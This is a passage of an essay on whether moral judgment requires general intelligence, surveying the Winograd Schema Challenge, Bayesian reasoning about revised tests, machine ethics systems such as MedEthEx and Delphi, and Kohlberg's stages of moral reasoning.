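Working out what a pronoun refers to seemed a better candidate for a task that needs general intelligence. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the example, city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. A reader seems to need some idea of why officials refuse permits to tell who is meant.

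Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom developed the test with Levesque, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each schema was a pair of sentences that differed in a word or two, and the examiner picked one of the pair at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average, while people score about 95 per cent. The test's creators also tried to exclude pairs that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar that was going "fast".

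Some of the schemas seemed to need a little moral knowledge. In one, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either very hurt or very ungrateful. To tell who "he" is in each version, a human reader relies on knowing that paying for someone's education is generous and that the recipient ought to be thankful.

In 2016 six systems entered the only competition, and the best scored 58 per cent on sixty related questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original questions to 2018, when a system scored 57.1 per cent. By late 2019 a fine-tuned language model called RoBERTa had reached 90.1 per cent.

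Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the machines had beaten the test without acquiring reliable common sense. Simple patterns were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. When other researchers removed such clues and scored the test more strictly, the models did much worse. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for the choice.

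A hundred questions are enough to distinguish a system that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is guessing, so the number of questions was not the problem. The creators say their mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people do, and the same kind of assumption had proved wrong for chess.

Several people had warned the challenge's creators. Hofstadter, who had already been proved wrong once, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

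Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the schemas with looser tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day, and they work out what pronouns refer to in the process. So machines have passed the Winograd test twice, first with a network tuned for that kind of question and then with systems that can do many other things. Only the first pass supports the sceptical conclusion of 2022.

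### Right once and right every time

The newer systems still make mistakes that look absurd next to their successes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and must count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

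The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try and, given several tries, succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right in every repeated run and on every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

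For the best models, much of this drop may come from small error rates compounding across questions. A system that gets each answer right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, will get all four right only about 89 per cent of the time. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions, because the researchers built each family from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Still, occasional failures on questions a child could answer matter to anyone relying on a model.

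Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. This fits what the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988, that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult level and very hard to give it the perception of a one-year-old.

Models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four small or older models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, asking each wording several times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. On a test of common misconceptions, answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small Chinese model, disagreed in 6.6 per cent of repeats and 17.2 per cent of comparisons between wordings. Larger and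 newer models may well be more consistent. Still, one good answer about a pronoun or a promise shows that a system can produce such an answer, but is much weaker evidence of how it will respond to a different wording.

### How items leave the list

When people strike an item off a list of things machines can't do, they may have learned quite different things:

- Someone finds a narrow method. This happened with chess, and with Winograd schemas in 2019. The task turns out not to need general intelligence, and the machine that does it may be useless for anything else.
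- The item falls together with many others. Language models came to translate, summarise, write programs and work out pronouns at around the same time, from much the same training. This doesn't show that each task needed a general system, but it is some evidence that the system is general.
- People redefine the item. "Understanding language" once meant responding sensibly to what someone says, and many people now use it for something that has to lie behind the response. The old item has gone and a new one has taken its name.

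Other items remain on the list of things thought to need general intelligence, such as answering easy visual questions without ever making a mistake and enjoying strawberries and cream. Testers can check the first, but nobody knows how to check the second.

A task can also move between these groups. If a language model, rather than Deep Blue, had been the first machine to beat the world chess champion, people might still believe that chess needs general intelligence. But a general system doing a task first doesn't show that a narrow one couldn't do it. This matters for the claim that moral judgment needs general intelligence, because the first machines to give good moral verdicts over a wide range of cases may also be the first with a wide range of other abilities.

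### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Critics who respond to each success by asking for a harder test are often accused of moving the goalposts. Simple probability helps show when the accusation is fair.

Suppose an unknown system passes a test, and we want to know whether it is general or narrow. The odds that it is general are the probability that it is general divided by the probability that it is narrow. By Bayes's rule, a pass changes the odds like this:

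odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a narrow system passes)

If a general system would pass the test with probability 0.95 and a narrow one with probability 0.01, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. Someone who had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the system was general (odds of 1 to 99) should now think the chance is about 49 per cent (odds of 95 to 99).

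Now suppose somebody invents a narrow method that passes the test with probability 0.9, and that any narrow system we meet is likely to use it. A pass now multiplies the odds of generality by 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06, so someone who started at 1 per cent stays at about 1 per cent. Passing has become nearly worthless as a sign of generality, although the test is unchanged. Failing is still evidence against generality, but it now halves the odds instead of dividing them by about 20.

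Hofstadter had assumed that a narrow program had almost no chance of beating every human player at chess. When Deep Blue did, he had to revise that estimate. He then applied the lesson to Winograd schemas eight years before any machine did well on them, which is a good sign of his honesty. When Boutilier questioned the Winograd test's creators, he was in effect also asking them to state their estimates in advance.

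A revised test should be one that the known narrow method would fail but most people and general systems would pass. The simplest revision is often to add a second, unrelated test. If a general system has a 0.95 chance of passing each test, while a chess program has a 0.9 chance of passing the first and only a 0.01 chance of also translating a letter well, then passing both multiplies the odds of generality by (0.95 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01), or about 100. This restores roughly the strength of evidence that the first test had lost. The calculation assumes that passing one test doesn't make either kind of system more likely to pass the other. If the same shortcut works on both tests, such as relying on the same telltale words, the true figure is lower.

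Other revisions are ways to avoid admitting a mistake. A person who said that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion was wrong, even though Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate is. The calculation concerns what we can infer about the rest of a system when it passes a test, and it doesn't change the fact that the system passed.

It is also an evasion to demand more of a machine just because its method is mechanical, without identifying a narrow method, as Turing expected critics to do. A critic who would discount any performance on those grounds would be more candid to say so at the start, because no test could change that critic's odds. Kocijan and colleagues come close to this position when they write that the abilities of ChatGPT, "even if consistent", are not proof of an artificially intelligent agent. They are strictly right, since even a factor of 95 is not proof, but a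 reader would like to know what they would accept as good evidence.

Enthusiasts have an evasion of their own, which is to go on multiplying by 95 after someone has found the narrow method.

The same rules apply to a moral quiz. If testers find that a program condemns every story containing the word "steal", they can fairly add follow-up questions like those of Turing's examiner. Once a program answers fifty of these correctly, in several wordings, the testers may look for another shortcut, but they should count the passes unless they find one.

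## Machine ethics, from hand-written rules to Delphi

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy's answer was "nothing", which would make it proper for researchers to try to build machines that decide court cases. Weizenbaum called even asking the question a monstrous obscenity.

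Weizenbaum had come to the subject through his own program ELIZA, published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning them into a question. It understood nothing, but Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* describes people who sat at the terminal for hours, and others who refused to let him record their conversations because they were private. Some psychiatrists hoped computers would soon treat patients.

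### Calculating and judging

In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In another passage he declines to call what a computer does "judgment", describing its decision as a calculation that comes from logic alone and could have only one outcome.

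The point about outcomes is weak. For all anyone knows, a judge's brain also allows only one outcome, and a program that chooses at random among several is no closer to judging. Weizenbaum himself compared computers' decisions to sophisticated coin-flipping. His point about bases is better. Suppose a program sentences burglars by postcode and, nine times out of ten, happens to give the same sentence a careful judge would have given. Its moral performance is good, but the burglars could fairly complain, because where they live has nothing to do with what they deserve.

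McCarthy replied in a review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He stood by his question but wanted it to say "eventually tell" and to cover only things that one person can reliably teach another. The second change is shrewd because if experienced judges know something they can't teach even to younger judges, our failure to tell it to a computer doesn't show a limit specific to computers. McCarthy also saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. He reviewed the book for *Physics Today* as well, and a reader's letter there, *Book-review complaint* (1977), called the choice of reviewer very unfortunate.

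Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He also objected that McCarthy had misread him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must always be *alien* to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

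Weizenbaum was therefore rejecting the claim that general intelligence is sufficient for moral judgment, at least in the matters that judges and therapists handle. He objected to how a machine acquires its intelligence, so he thought making it more intelligent would not help. He did not say that moral judgment requires general intelligence.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, summarized the book's argument in three steps. First, it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. Therefore, it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Buchanan replied that treating people as anonymous is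 sometimes desirable, as in voting. He also thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show how it got from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. Several builders of ethical programs later also aimed to make their programs' reasoning open to inspection.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought Weizenbaum's case against AI was mostly repeated assertion of a personal faith, but he found one idea in it persuasive. He wrote in *Weizenbaum book* (1976) that compassion and judgment need "the life-long experience of having been human", which he summed up as having shared love. This claim has the same form as the necessity claim, but it requires a human life instead of general intelligence. A person of very modest abilities would therefore meet Lederberg's condition, while a brilliant machine would not.

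### What the field expected before language models

Machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account, became a recognised field in the 2000s. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and many later writers adopted his vocabulary.

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
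- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine gives customers the right money without representing honesty in any way.
- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and works out what to do from them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out a move.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and can generally justify them, as an ordinary adult can.

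In a later restatement, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor wrote that robots might one day act *from* ethical principles and not only according to them. Kant made the same distinction with his example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business.

Moor observed that we usually credit full ethical agents with consciousness, intentionality and free will. He left open whether a machine could have all three, and advised researchers to work meanwhile on explicit ethical agents, which need none of them. He thought even these would be extremely difficult to build, because people don't understand ethics very well and because a machine told to avoid harm must know a great deal to recognise it. So he did not think moral judgment in the broad sense required consciousness or general intelligence, although he expected a machine with little knowledge of the world to judge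 badly.

Unlike Moor, the roboticist Alan Winfield connected full ethical agency with intelligence. He writes in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that there is a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents, since full ones "would almost certainly need something approaching human equivalent intelligence". This is one of the few plain statements of anything like the necessity claim, and it covers only full agents. Winfield thought that researchers were already beginning to build explicit ones. In 2014 he and his colleagues had programmed a small robot to predict the outcome of each action open to it, and to head off another robot, standing in for a human, that was about to roll into a hole. It did well when there was one robot to save, but with two it sometimes wavered for so long that both fell in.

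Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) was the field's first widely read book. It places machines along two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A gun with a childproof catch is low on both, though its design reflects somebody's values. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity. Wallach and Allen use the term "functional morality" for the range between such devices and full moral agents, where the machine itself can assess some of the ethically important features of a situation and respond to them.

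They described two ways to build such a machine. A top-down design derives verdicts from an ethical theory, while a bottom-up design lets the machine learn from cases or experience, as a child does. They expected a good system to combine the two, and suspected that it would also need something like emotions, social understanding and perhaps a body. But they treated these as engineering questions. If a machine behaved well enough, its designers need not worry that it lacked consciousness. Allen had earlier helped to propose a moral version of Turing's test in the same spirit. Their functional morality comes in degrees, and a machine can have some of it long before it has general intelligence, so they too tied moral judgment to neither general intelligence nor consciousness.

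Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was less hopeful. In *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI* (2008), he separated reasoning about ethics from making ethical decisions. He thought ethical reasoning differs from other reasoning mainly in being very hard, because it involves drawing analogies, working out whether vague precepts apply and settling conflicts between them. A program could in principle do this, just as it could reason about tax law. But to make an ethical decision, he argued, an agent must know what it is like for its self-interest to conflict with ethics. He imagined a program that appears to face such a conflict and argued that the conflict would not be real.

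On ethical reasoning, McDermott came fairly close to the necessity claim, because it relies on analogies and vague precepts, which narrow programs handle worst. For ethical decisions, he thought the obstacle was that the machine wants nothing it ought not to have, rather than a lack of intelligence or consciousness as such. This requirement seems too strict for moral judgment. A retired judge who reads about a stranger's broken contract feels no temptation and can still say who was in the wrong. The requirement is more plausible for moral motivation, since we would hardly praise a cash machine for never stealing.

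### How MedEthEx learned to weigh duties

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built one of the first explicit ethical agents with Chris Armen, and described it in *MedEthEx: A Prototype Medical Ethics Advisor* (2006). It dealt with a single dilemma: when a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health-care worker has recommended, should the worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

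MedEthEx used three duties that the Andersons took from a standard approach in medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. No duty always overrides the others, and the difficulty with theories of this type is that they give no procedure for weighing the duties. Each option had a score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction).

An irrational fear of medicines might lead a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Because of that fear, his refusal is not fully autonomous.

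| Duty | Try again | Accept refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program learned from cases like this one, each labelled with the answer that ethicists would give. It used a method called inductive logic programming, which starts with a rule so loose that it approves of everything. The method tightens the rule until it stops approving of the wrong options, then adds an alternative condition whenever the tightened rule misses a right one, and repeats this until the rule fits every case. MedEthEx ended up preferring an option to its rival if at least one of four conditions held:

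- it scores at least 3 points better on autonomy;
- it scores at least 1 point better on avoiding harm, and at most 2 worse on autonomy;
- it scores at least 3 points better on doing good, and at most 2 worse on autonomy;
- it scores at most 1 point worse on avoiding harm, 3 worse on doing good and 1 worse on autonomy.

Trying again with the frightened patient meets the second and third conditions, and accepting his refusal meets none. If he had refused on religious grounds after full reflection, accepting would score +2 on autonomy and trying again would score −1. The difference of 3 meets the first condition, so the worker should accept, even though the patient will probably die. In plain terms, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

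The dilemma allows eighteen combinations of scores. MedEthEx learned its rule from four of them and gave the answers the Andersons counted as correct on the other fourteen. The Andersons took these answers from a published discussion by two bioethicists and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. They pointed out that nobody had stated the rule before the program found it. A person can inspect the rule, as Buchanan had wanted, and disagree with a particular number.

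Fourteen out of fourteen is less impressive than it sounds, because all the cases have the same structure. People also had to do the hardest work. They had to listen to the patient, decide that his fear made his refusal less than fully autonomous, and enter answers that MedEthEx could use to set the scores. The program couldn't handle a case in which a nurse overhears a colleague's secret, because it couldn't read the story, had no duty of confidentiality, and could only choose between accepting a refusal and challenging it. For each new kind of dilemma, people would have had to supply new duties, options and cases.

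### A moral direction in a language model

A program that learns from text may at least read the story. Shortly before Delphi, Patrick Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and colleagues looked for moral knowledge in a language model that nobody had trained to make moral judgments. Their paper, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (2022), first appeared in 2021.

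The model was a version of BERT, a Google network that could not hold a conversation. It turns any sentence into a list of hundreds of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings usually lie close together. Schramowski and his colleagues took actions that people generally approve or disapprove of, such as smiling and murdering, put them into questions about whether one should do them, and calculated the point for each question. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which points are most spread out. That direction ran roughly from things one shouldn't do to things one should.

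Any new phrase then gets a score:

score = (point for the phrase − average point) · *d*

Here *d* is the direction, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A simplified example has two dimensions instead of hundreds, with *d* at (0.8, 0.6) and a phrase at (−1, −0.5) from the average. The phrase's score is −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1, which puts it on the side of things one shouldn't do.

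The scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the same phrases. They also depended on context, so "killing time" scored much better than "killing people". The researchers then used the direction to steer another language model away from writing abusive text.

A direction that separates smiling from murder might track pleasantness more than morality, since the two often coincide. Even so, the result suggests that text contains a good deal of information about what people approve of, and that a fairly small network can pick it up while learning something else. In the terms used here, this is a limited form of moral knowledge. It is harder to call it moral judgment, because BERT did not output a verdict and the researchers computed one from its internal numbers.

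### Delphi

Delphi gave moral verdicts on almost anything people typed. Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021 with a paper, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, followed in 2025.

They trained it on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments on everyday situations. Most came from existing datasets. For one of these, paid crowd workers in the United States had read situations from advice columns and internet forums and written down the rules of thumb that applied. Other examples came from short stories about people who keep or break a norm, a collection of biased remarks, and ETHICS, a set of moral test questions for language models.

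The network was a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Other researchers had already fine-tuned it on questions about common sense, and Jiang and her colleagues fine-tuned it again on the Norm Bank. It could generate a free-form comment on an action ("it's rude"), indicate agreement or disagreement with a moral statement, or select the more acceptable of two actions.

Crowd workers then checked Delphi's answers to situations outside its training set and accepted up to 92.1 per cent of them. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was about sixteen times as large and could do far more things, but scored only 52.3 per cent when given no examples. Jiang and her colleagues concluded that size alone does not give a language model human values.

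The comparison somewhat overstates Delphi's advantage. Delphi had been trained on over a million questions in the right format and GPT-3 on none, so GPT-3 failed some questions because it hadn't picked up what kind of answer the researchers wanted. It did much better with a few dozen examples in its prompt, though still worse than Delphi. The figures still show that in 2021 the more general of two systems could easily be worse at giving moral verdicts.

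Delphi's best answers took account of small changes in a situation. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as fine, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. It rated ignoring a phone call as rude, but ignoring one from an unknown number as fine. The Norm Bank is very unlikely to have contained all of these situations, so Delphi must have generalised from others.

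The institute put Delphi on a public website, and visitors soon found much worse answers. One was that you should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. Others were that being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay, and that a white man walking towards you at night is okay but a Black man doing so is concerning. The answer about genocide looks like a shortcut of the kind that solved some Winograd schemas. In most everyday stories, an action that makes everybody happy is a good one, and the words about making everybody happy apparently outweighed the word "genocide".

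### The argument over Delphi

Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and colleagues responded within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They mainly objected that Delphi's makers had confused description with prescription. The Norm Bank records what some crowd workers thought about some situations. A system that learns from it can at most predict what such people would say, but Delphi's outputs stated that things *were* wrong and what users *should* do. Adding up many people's opinions does not turn them into an ethical truth, and it can hide the view of a minority that has good reason to disagree. The 1949 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* expressed a similar fear of ethics by majority.

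They also objected that a one-line description leaves out most of what matters in a real situation, and that Delphi would answer anyway, without requesting more detail or giving reasons. People can be asked to defend their moral judgments and may change their minds in the process. Nobody could hold Delphi to account like this, and Talat and her colleagues worried that users would treat it as an authority. They thought machine ethics should concentrate instead on making the systems people already use transparent and accountable to the people they affect.

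Delphi's makers replied in notes on the website and in later versions of the paper. They said Delphi was an experiment in describing people's moral sense from the bottom up, an approach they traced to an early paper by the philosopher John Rawls, and that they had never meant it to give advice. They added warnings that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of American crowd workers, and retrained it to reduce racist and sexist answers. They agreed that it had serious gaps, especially in its knowledge of other cultures, and proposed adding some top-down rules. But they argued that designers couldn't leave morality out, because a chatbot asked about genocide has to answer somehow, and a hate speech filter already makes moral distinctions, whether or not its designers call them that.

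Both sides seem partly right. Talat and her colleagues were right that a prediction of what crowd workers would say is not a reason to do anything, and a website that answered "should I" with "you should" was a strange way to publish a description. But the makers' last point is stronger now, because hundreds of millions of people put moral questions to chatbots, and developers have to decide how the chatbots will respond.

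The charge of confusing description with prescription also doesn't settle whether Delphi made moral judgments in the broad sense. Many people adopt the moral opinions of those around them without examining them. We may think less of such opinions, but we usually still consider them moral opinions.

### Does any of this count against the necessity claim?

Moral judgment, in the broad sense, does not require general intelligence. Delphi gave moral verdicts on a very wide range of situations, and most people who checked them found them acceptable, yet it could not plan a journey, write a working program or explain its own answers. It resembles the imaginary program that can rule on neighbours' quarrels and do nothing else.

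MedEthEx is narrower than Delphi but a weaker counterexample, because people did so much of its judging for it. Delphi didn't need people to supply scores, but it was not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. It started from a network trained on an enormous amount of text, which could have been fine-tuned to translate or summarise instead. A defender of the necessity claim could say that this broad training made Delphi's moral judgment possible. That may well be so, but broad training is still a long way from general intelligence. The defender would have to weaken the claim to something like "moral judgment over a wide range of cases needs wide knowledge", which hardly anyone would dispute.

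Another fallback position is that only *reliable* moral judgment needs general intelligence. Delphi's answer about genocide is some evidence for this, and so is Moor's point about recognising harm. The conjecture is reasonable, but people made the same one about playing chess and resolving pronouns, and a few bad failures in one system from 2021 don't show whether a better narrow system was possible.

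Some philosophers reject the comparison because they think these systems do not judge at all. Robert Sparrow, in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not for just anyone in the same situation. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to leave her job to nurse her father. She can ask friends what they think, but she can't simply adopt their answer, as she could if the question were about his dosage, because she has to be able to live with the decision as her own. Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. "You must forgive him" means much more from someone who has forgiven a great wrong than from someone who has never suffered one. A machine has no such life, so on his view engineers could build at best a shallow imitation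 of ethics.

Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Moral zombies: why algorithms are not moral agents* (2021). She argues that algorithms feel nothing, and that an agent that doesn't know what pain or pleasure is like can't really understand why hurting someone matters. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a code a machine could follow, and that even a machine that did the right thing couldn't do it for the right reasons.

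Their argument about codes works better against MedEthEx than against Delphi, which had no code to follow. The arguments from feeling and from having lived a life are harder to answer, because better performance would not refute them. But Sparrow's argument seems to fit some moral judgments, such as the daughter's decision and the demand to forgive, much better than others. It fits a court badly, since we want a defendant's sentence to depend as little as possible on the life the judge has led. It also fits moral criticism badly, since people regularly accept good criticism from strangers or from anonymous letters to a newspaper.

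None of these philosophers attributes Delphi's shortcomings to a lack of general intelligence. If Sparrow is right, a machine that outdid people in every science would be no closer to moral judgment unless it also had the appropriate kind of life. His argument therefore counts against the sufficiency claim at least as much as it counts against Delphi having moral judgment. Lederberg had said much the same about compassion and judgment in 1976. If Sparrow is right, McCarthy's question was also badly put, because a life is not knowledge that anyone could tell to a computer or to another judge.

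## Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, in people and in language models

Psychologists can test a version of the necessity claim on people. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that nobody reaches an advanced stage of moral reasoning without first reaching a matching stage of logical reasoning. He began this work in 1958, building on Jean Piaget's research. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, reports that Piaget found young children judging a misdeed mainly by the damage it did, and older children judging it by the motive. The change came between ages 10 and 12, just when children begin to reason about abstract possibilities, an ability Piaget called formal operations. This ability keeps developing until at least 16, so Kohlberg interviewed adolescents as well as children to see whether their moral thinking also kept developing.

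### Heinz and the drug

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't sell it for less or let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the drug?

Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave for their answers to moral dilemmas into six stages. He cared little whether they answered yes or no, and a person at any stage can give either answer.

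| Stage | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Nobody will punish him much for one little bottle | He will go to prison |
| 2. Self-interest | He needs his wife | She may die anyway while he sits in jail |
| 3. Good relationships | A loving husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
| 4. Law and order | He took on a duty to protect her, and can repay the druggist later | Society would collapse if everyone with a good excuse broke the law |
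| 5. Social contract | Laws exist to protect people's rights, and this one is failing to | People agreed on fair ways to change laws, and he should use them |
| 6. Universal principles | Anyone who might turn out to be the patient would put life before property | Other patients may need the drug as much, and his love gives her no stronger claim |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional. Most adults he studied reasoned at the conventional level. Stage 6 was so rare that he eventually dropped it from his scoring manual.

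### A ceiling on moral reasoning

*Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning* quotes Kohlberg as writing that a person's logical stage "puts a certain ceiling on the moral stage he can attain". A child who can reason only about concrete things can't get past stage 2. Someone with a partial grasp of formal operations can reach stage 3 or 4, and stages 5 and 6 require a full grasp. Kohlberg thought logical development was necessary but not sufficient for moral development, because many people reason better about logic than about morality.

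Kohlberg's view is milder than the necessity claim, because he held that only advanced moral reasoning needs general reasoning ability. A six-year-old who says that Heinz shouldn't steal because he will go to prison has made a moral judgment, though a crude one. Kohlberg also rejected the sufficiency claim, since a brilliant logician might never get beyond stage 2.

If the thesis is right, researchers who sort a few hundred teenagers by logical stage and by moral stage should find some who are advanced in both, some in neither, and some only in logic, but nobody who is advanced only in morality. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough to support the thesis, because both rise with age. Czyżowska (2013), in *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym*, points out that the thesis is part of a wider assumption that a person's thinking in different areas develops in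 parallel.

The psychologist Lawrence Walker published a better test in 1980, in which he exposed children who reasoned at stage 2 to stage 3 arguments. Only children who already had the matching level of logic and could see a situation from other people's points of view moved up to stage 3. This supports Kohlberg, although it concerns only one step, and a low one. Other researchers found people whose moral stage was ahead of their logical stage. Defenders of the thesis can blame measurement errors, but if they always do, no result could count against it.

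### Is it just a vocabulary test?

The ceiling may simply reflect how the interviews were scored. Kohlberg's interviewers scored what people could put into words, so an inarticulate person with good moral sense would get a low score.

James Rest's Defining Issues Test avoids part of this problem by letting people choose among reasons instead of producing them. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) explains that, for each of three or six dilemmas, a respondent makes a decision, rates the importance of twelve considerations and ranks the top four. The usual result, the P score, is the share of ranking points that go to postconventional considerations. First place earns 4 points, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1, so someone who ranks such considerations first and third gets 6 out of 10 on that dilemma, or 60 per cent. Rest also included a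 few lofty but meaningless statements to catch people who pick whatever sounds impressive.

The psychologist David Lykken suspected that even the Defining Issues Test measured little besides verbal ability. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders et al., 1995) checked this by comparing the test with measures of verbal ability and other markers of general intelligence. Gifted adolescents scored higher than their peers, but their better verbal ability seemed to account for the advantage. Rest's colleagues replied that P scores still predicted people's opinions on public issues after they had controlled for verbal ability. The test therefore probably measures something else as well, but strong verbal ability gives a large advantage, which matters a great deal when the test is given to a language model.

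### Gilligan's and Haidt's objections

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his stages from interviews with boys. She described two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treats Heinz's problem as a conflict between life and property, and says Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worries about what will happen to Heinz's wife if he goes to prison, and thinks Heinz and the druggist should keep talking until they find another way. Amy gets the lower score on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought she was reasoning well about care and relationships, which his higher stages left out.

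Later reviews found little or no average difference between men's and women's scores, so Gilligan's charge that the scale is biased against women has not held up well. Her point about Amy still holds, because the scale ranks talk of rights and principles above talk of relationships, and one could reasonably doubt that it should.

In 2001, Jonathan Haidt raised an objection that threatens the whole method. He argued that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and think up reasons afterwards, as a lawyer defends a client. His favourite evidence was a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Most people say this is wrong. When an interviewer rebuts their reasons one by one, many admit they have none left but still say it's wrong.

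If Haidt is right, Kohlberg's interviews mostly measured how well people argue for verdicts they had reached by means other than reasoning. The ceiling that intelligence seemed to set would then apply to skill in arguing, and a person of modest intelligence might judge very well. Haidt probably went too far, since people sometimes reason their way to a verdict they dislike. But his argument is a problem for anyone who dismisses a machine's moral reasons as mere talk, because many human moral reasons may be mere talk too.

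### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Kohlberg's theory deals with moral reasoning, and much less with whether people act on it. The obvious people to study for this are psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative and feel little guilt. If they make the same moral judgments as other people, sound moral judgment can exist without much moral motivation.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In some dilemmas, a person could save several lives by causing a death at a distance, such as by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley. In others, he would have to kill with his hands, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups were more willing to kill at a distance, and neither their answers nor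 their scores on a questionnaire in the Kohlberg tradition differed significantly. But the psychopaths' stress hormones hardly rose in a test that raised those of the other two groups.

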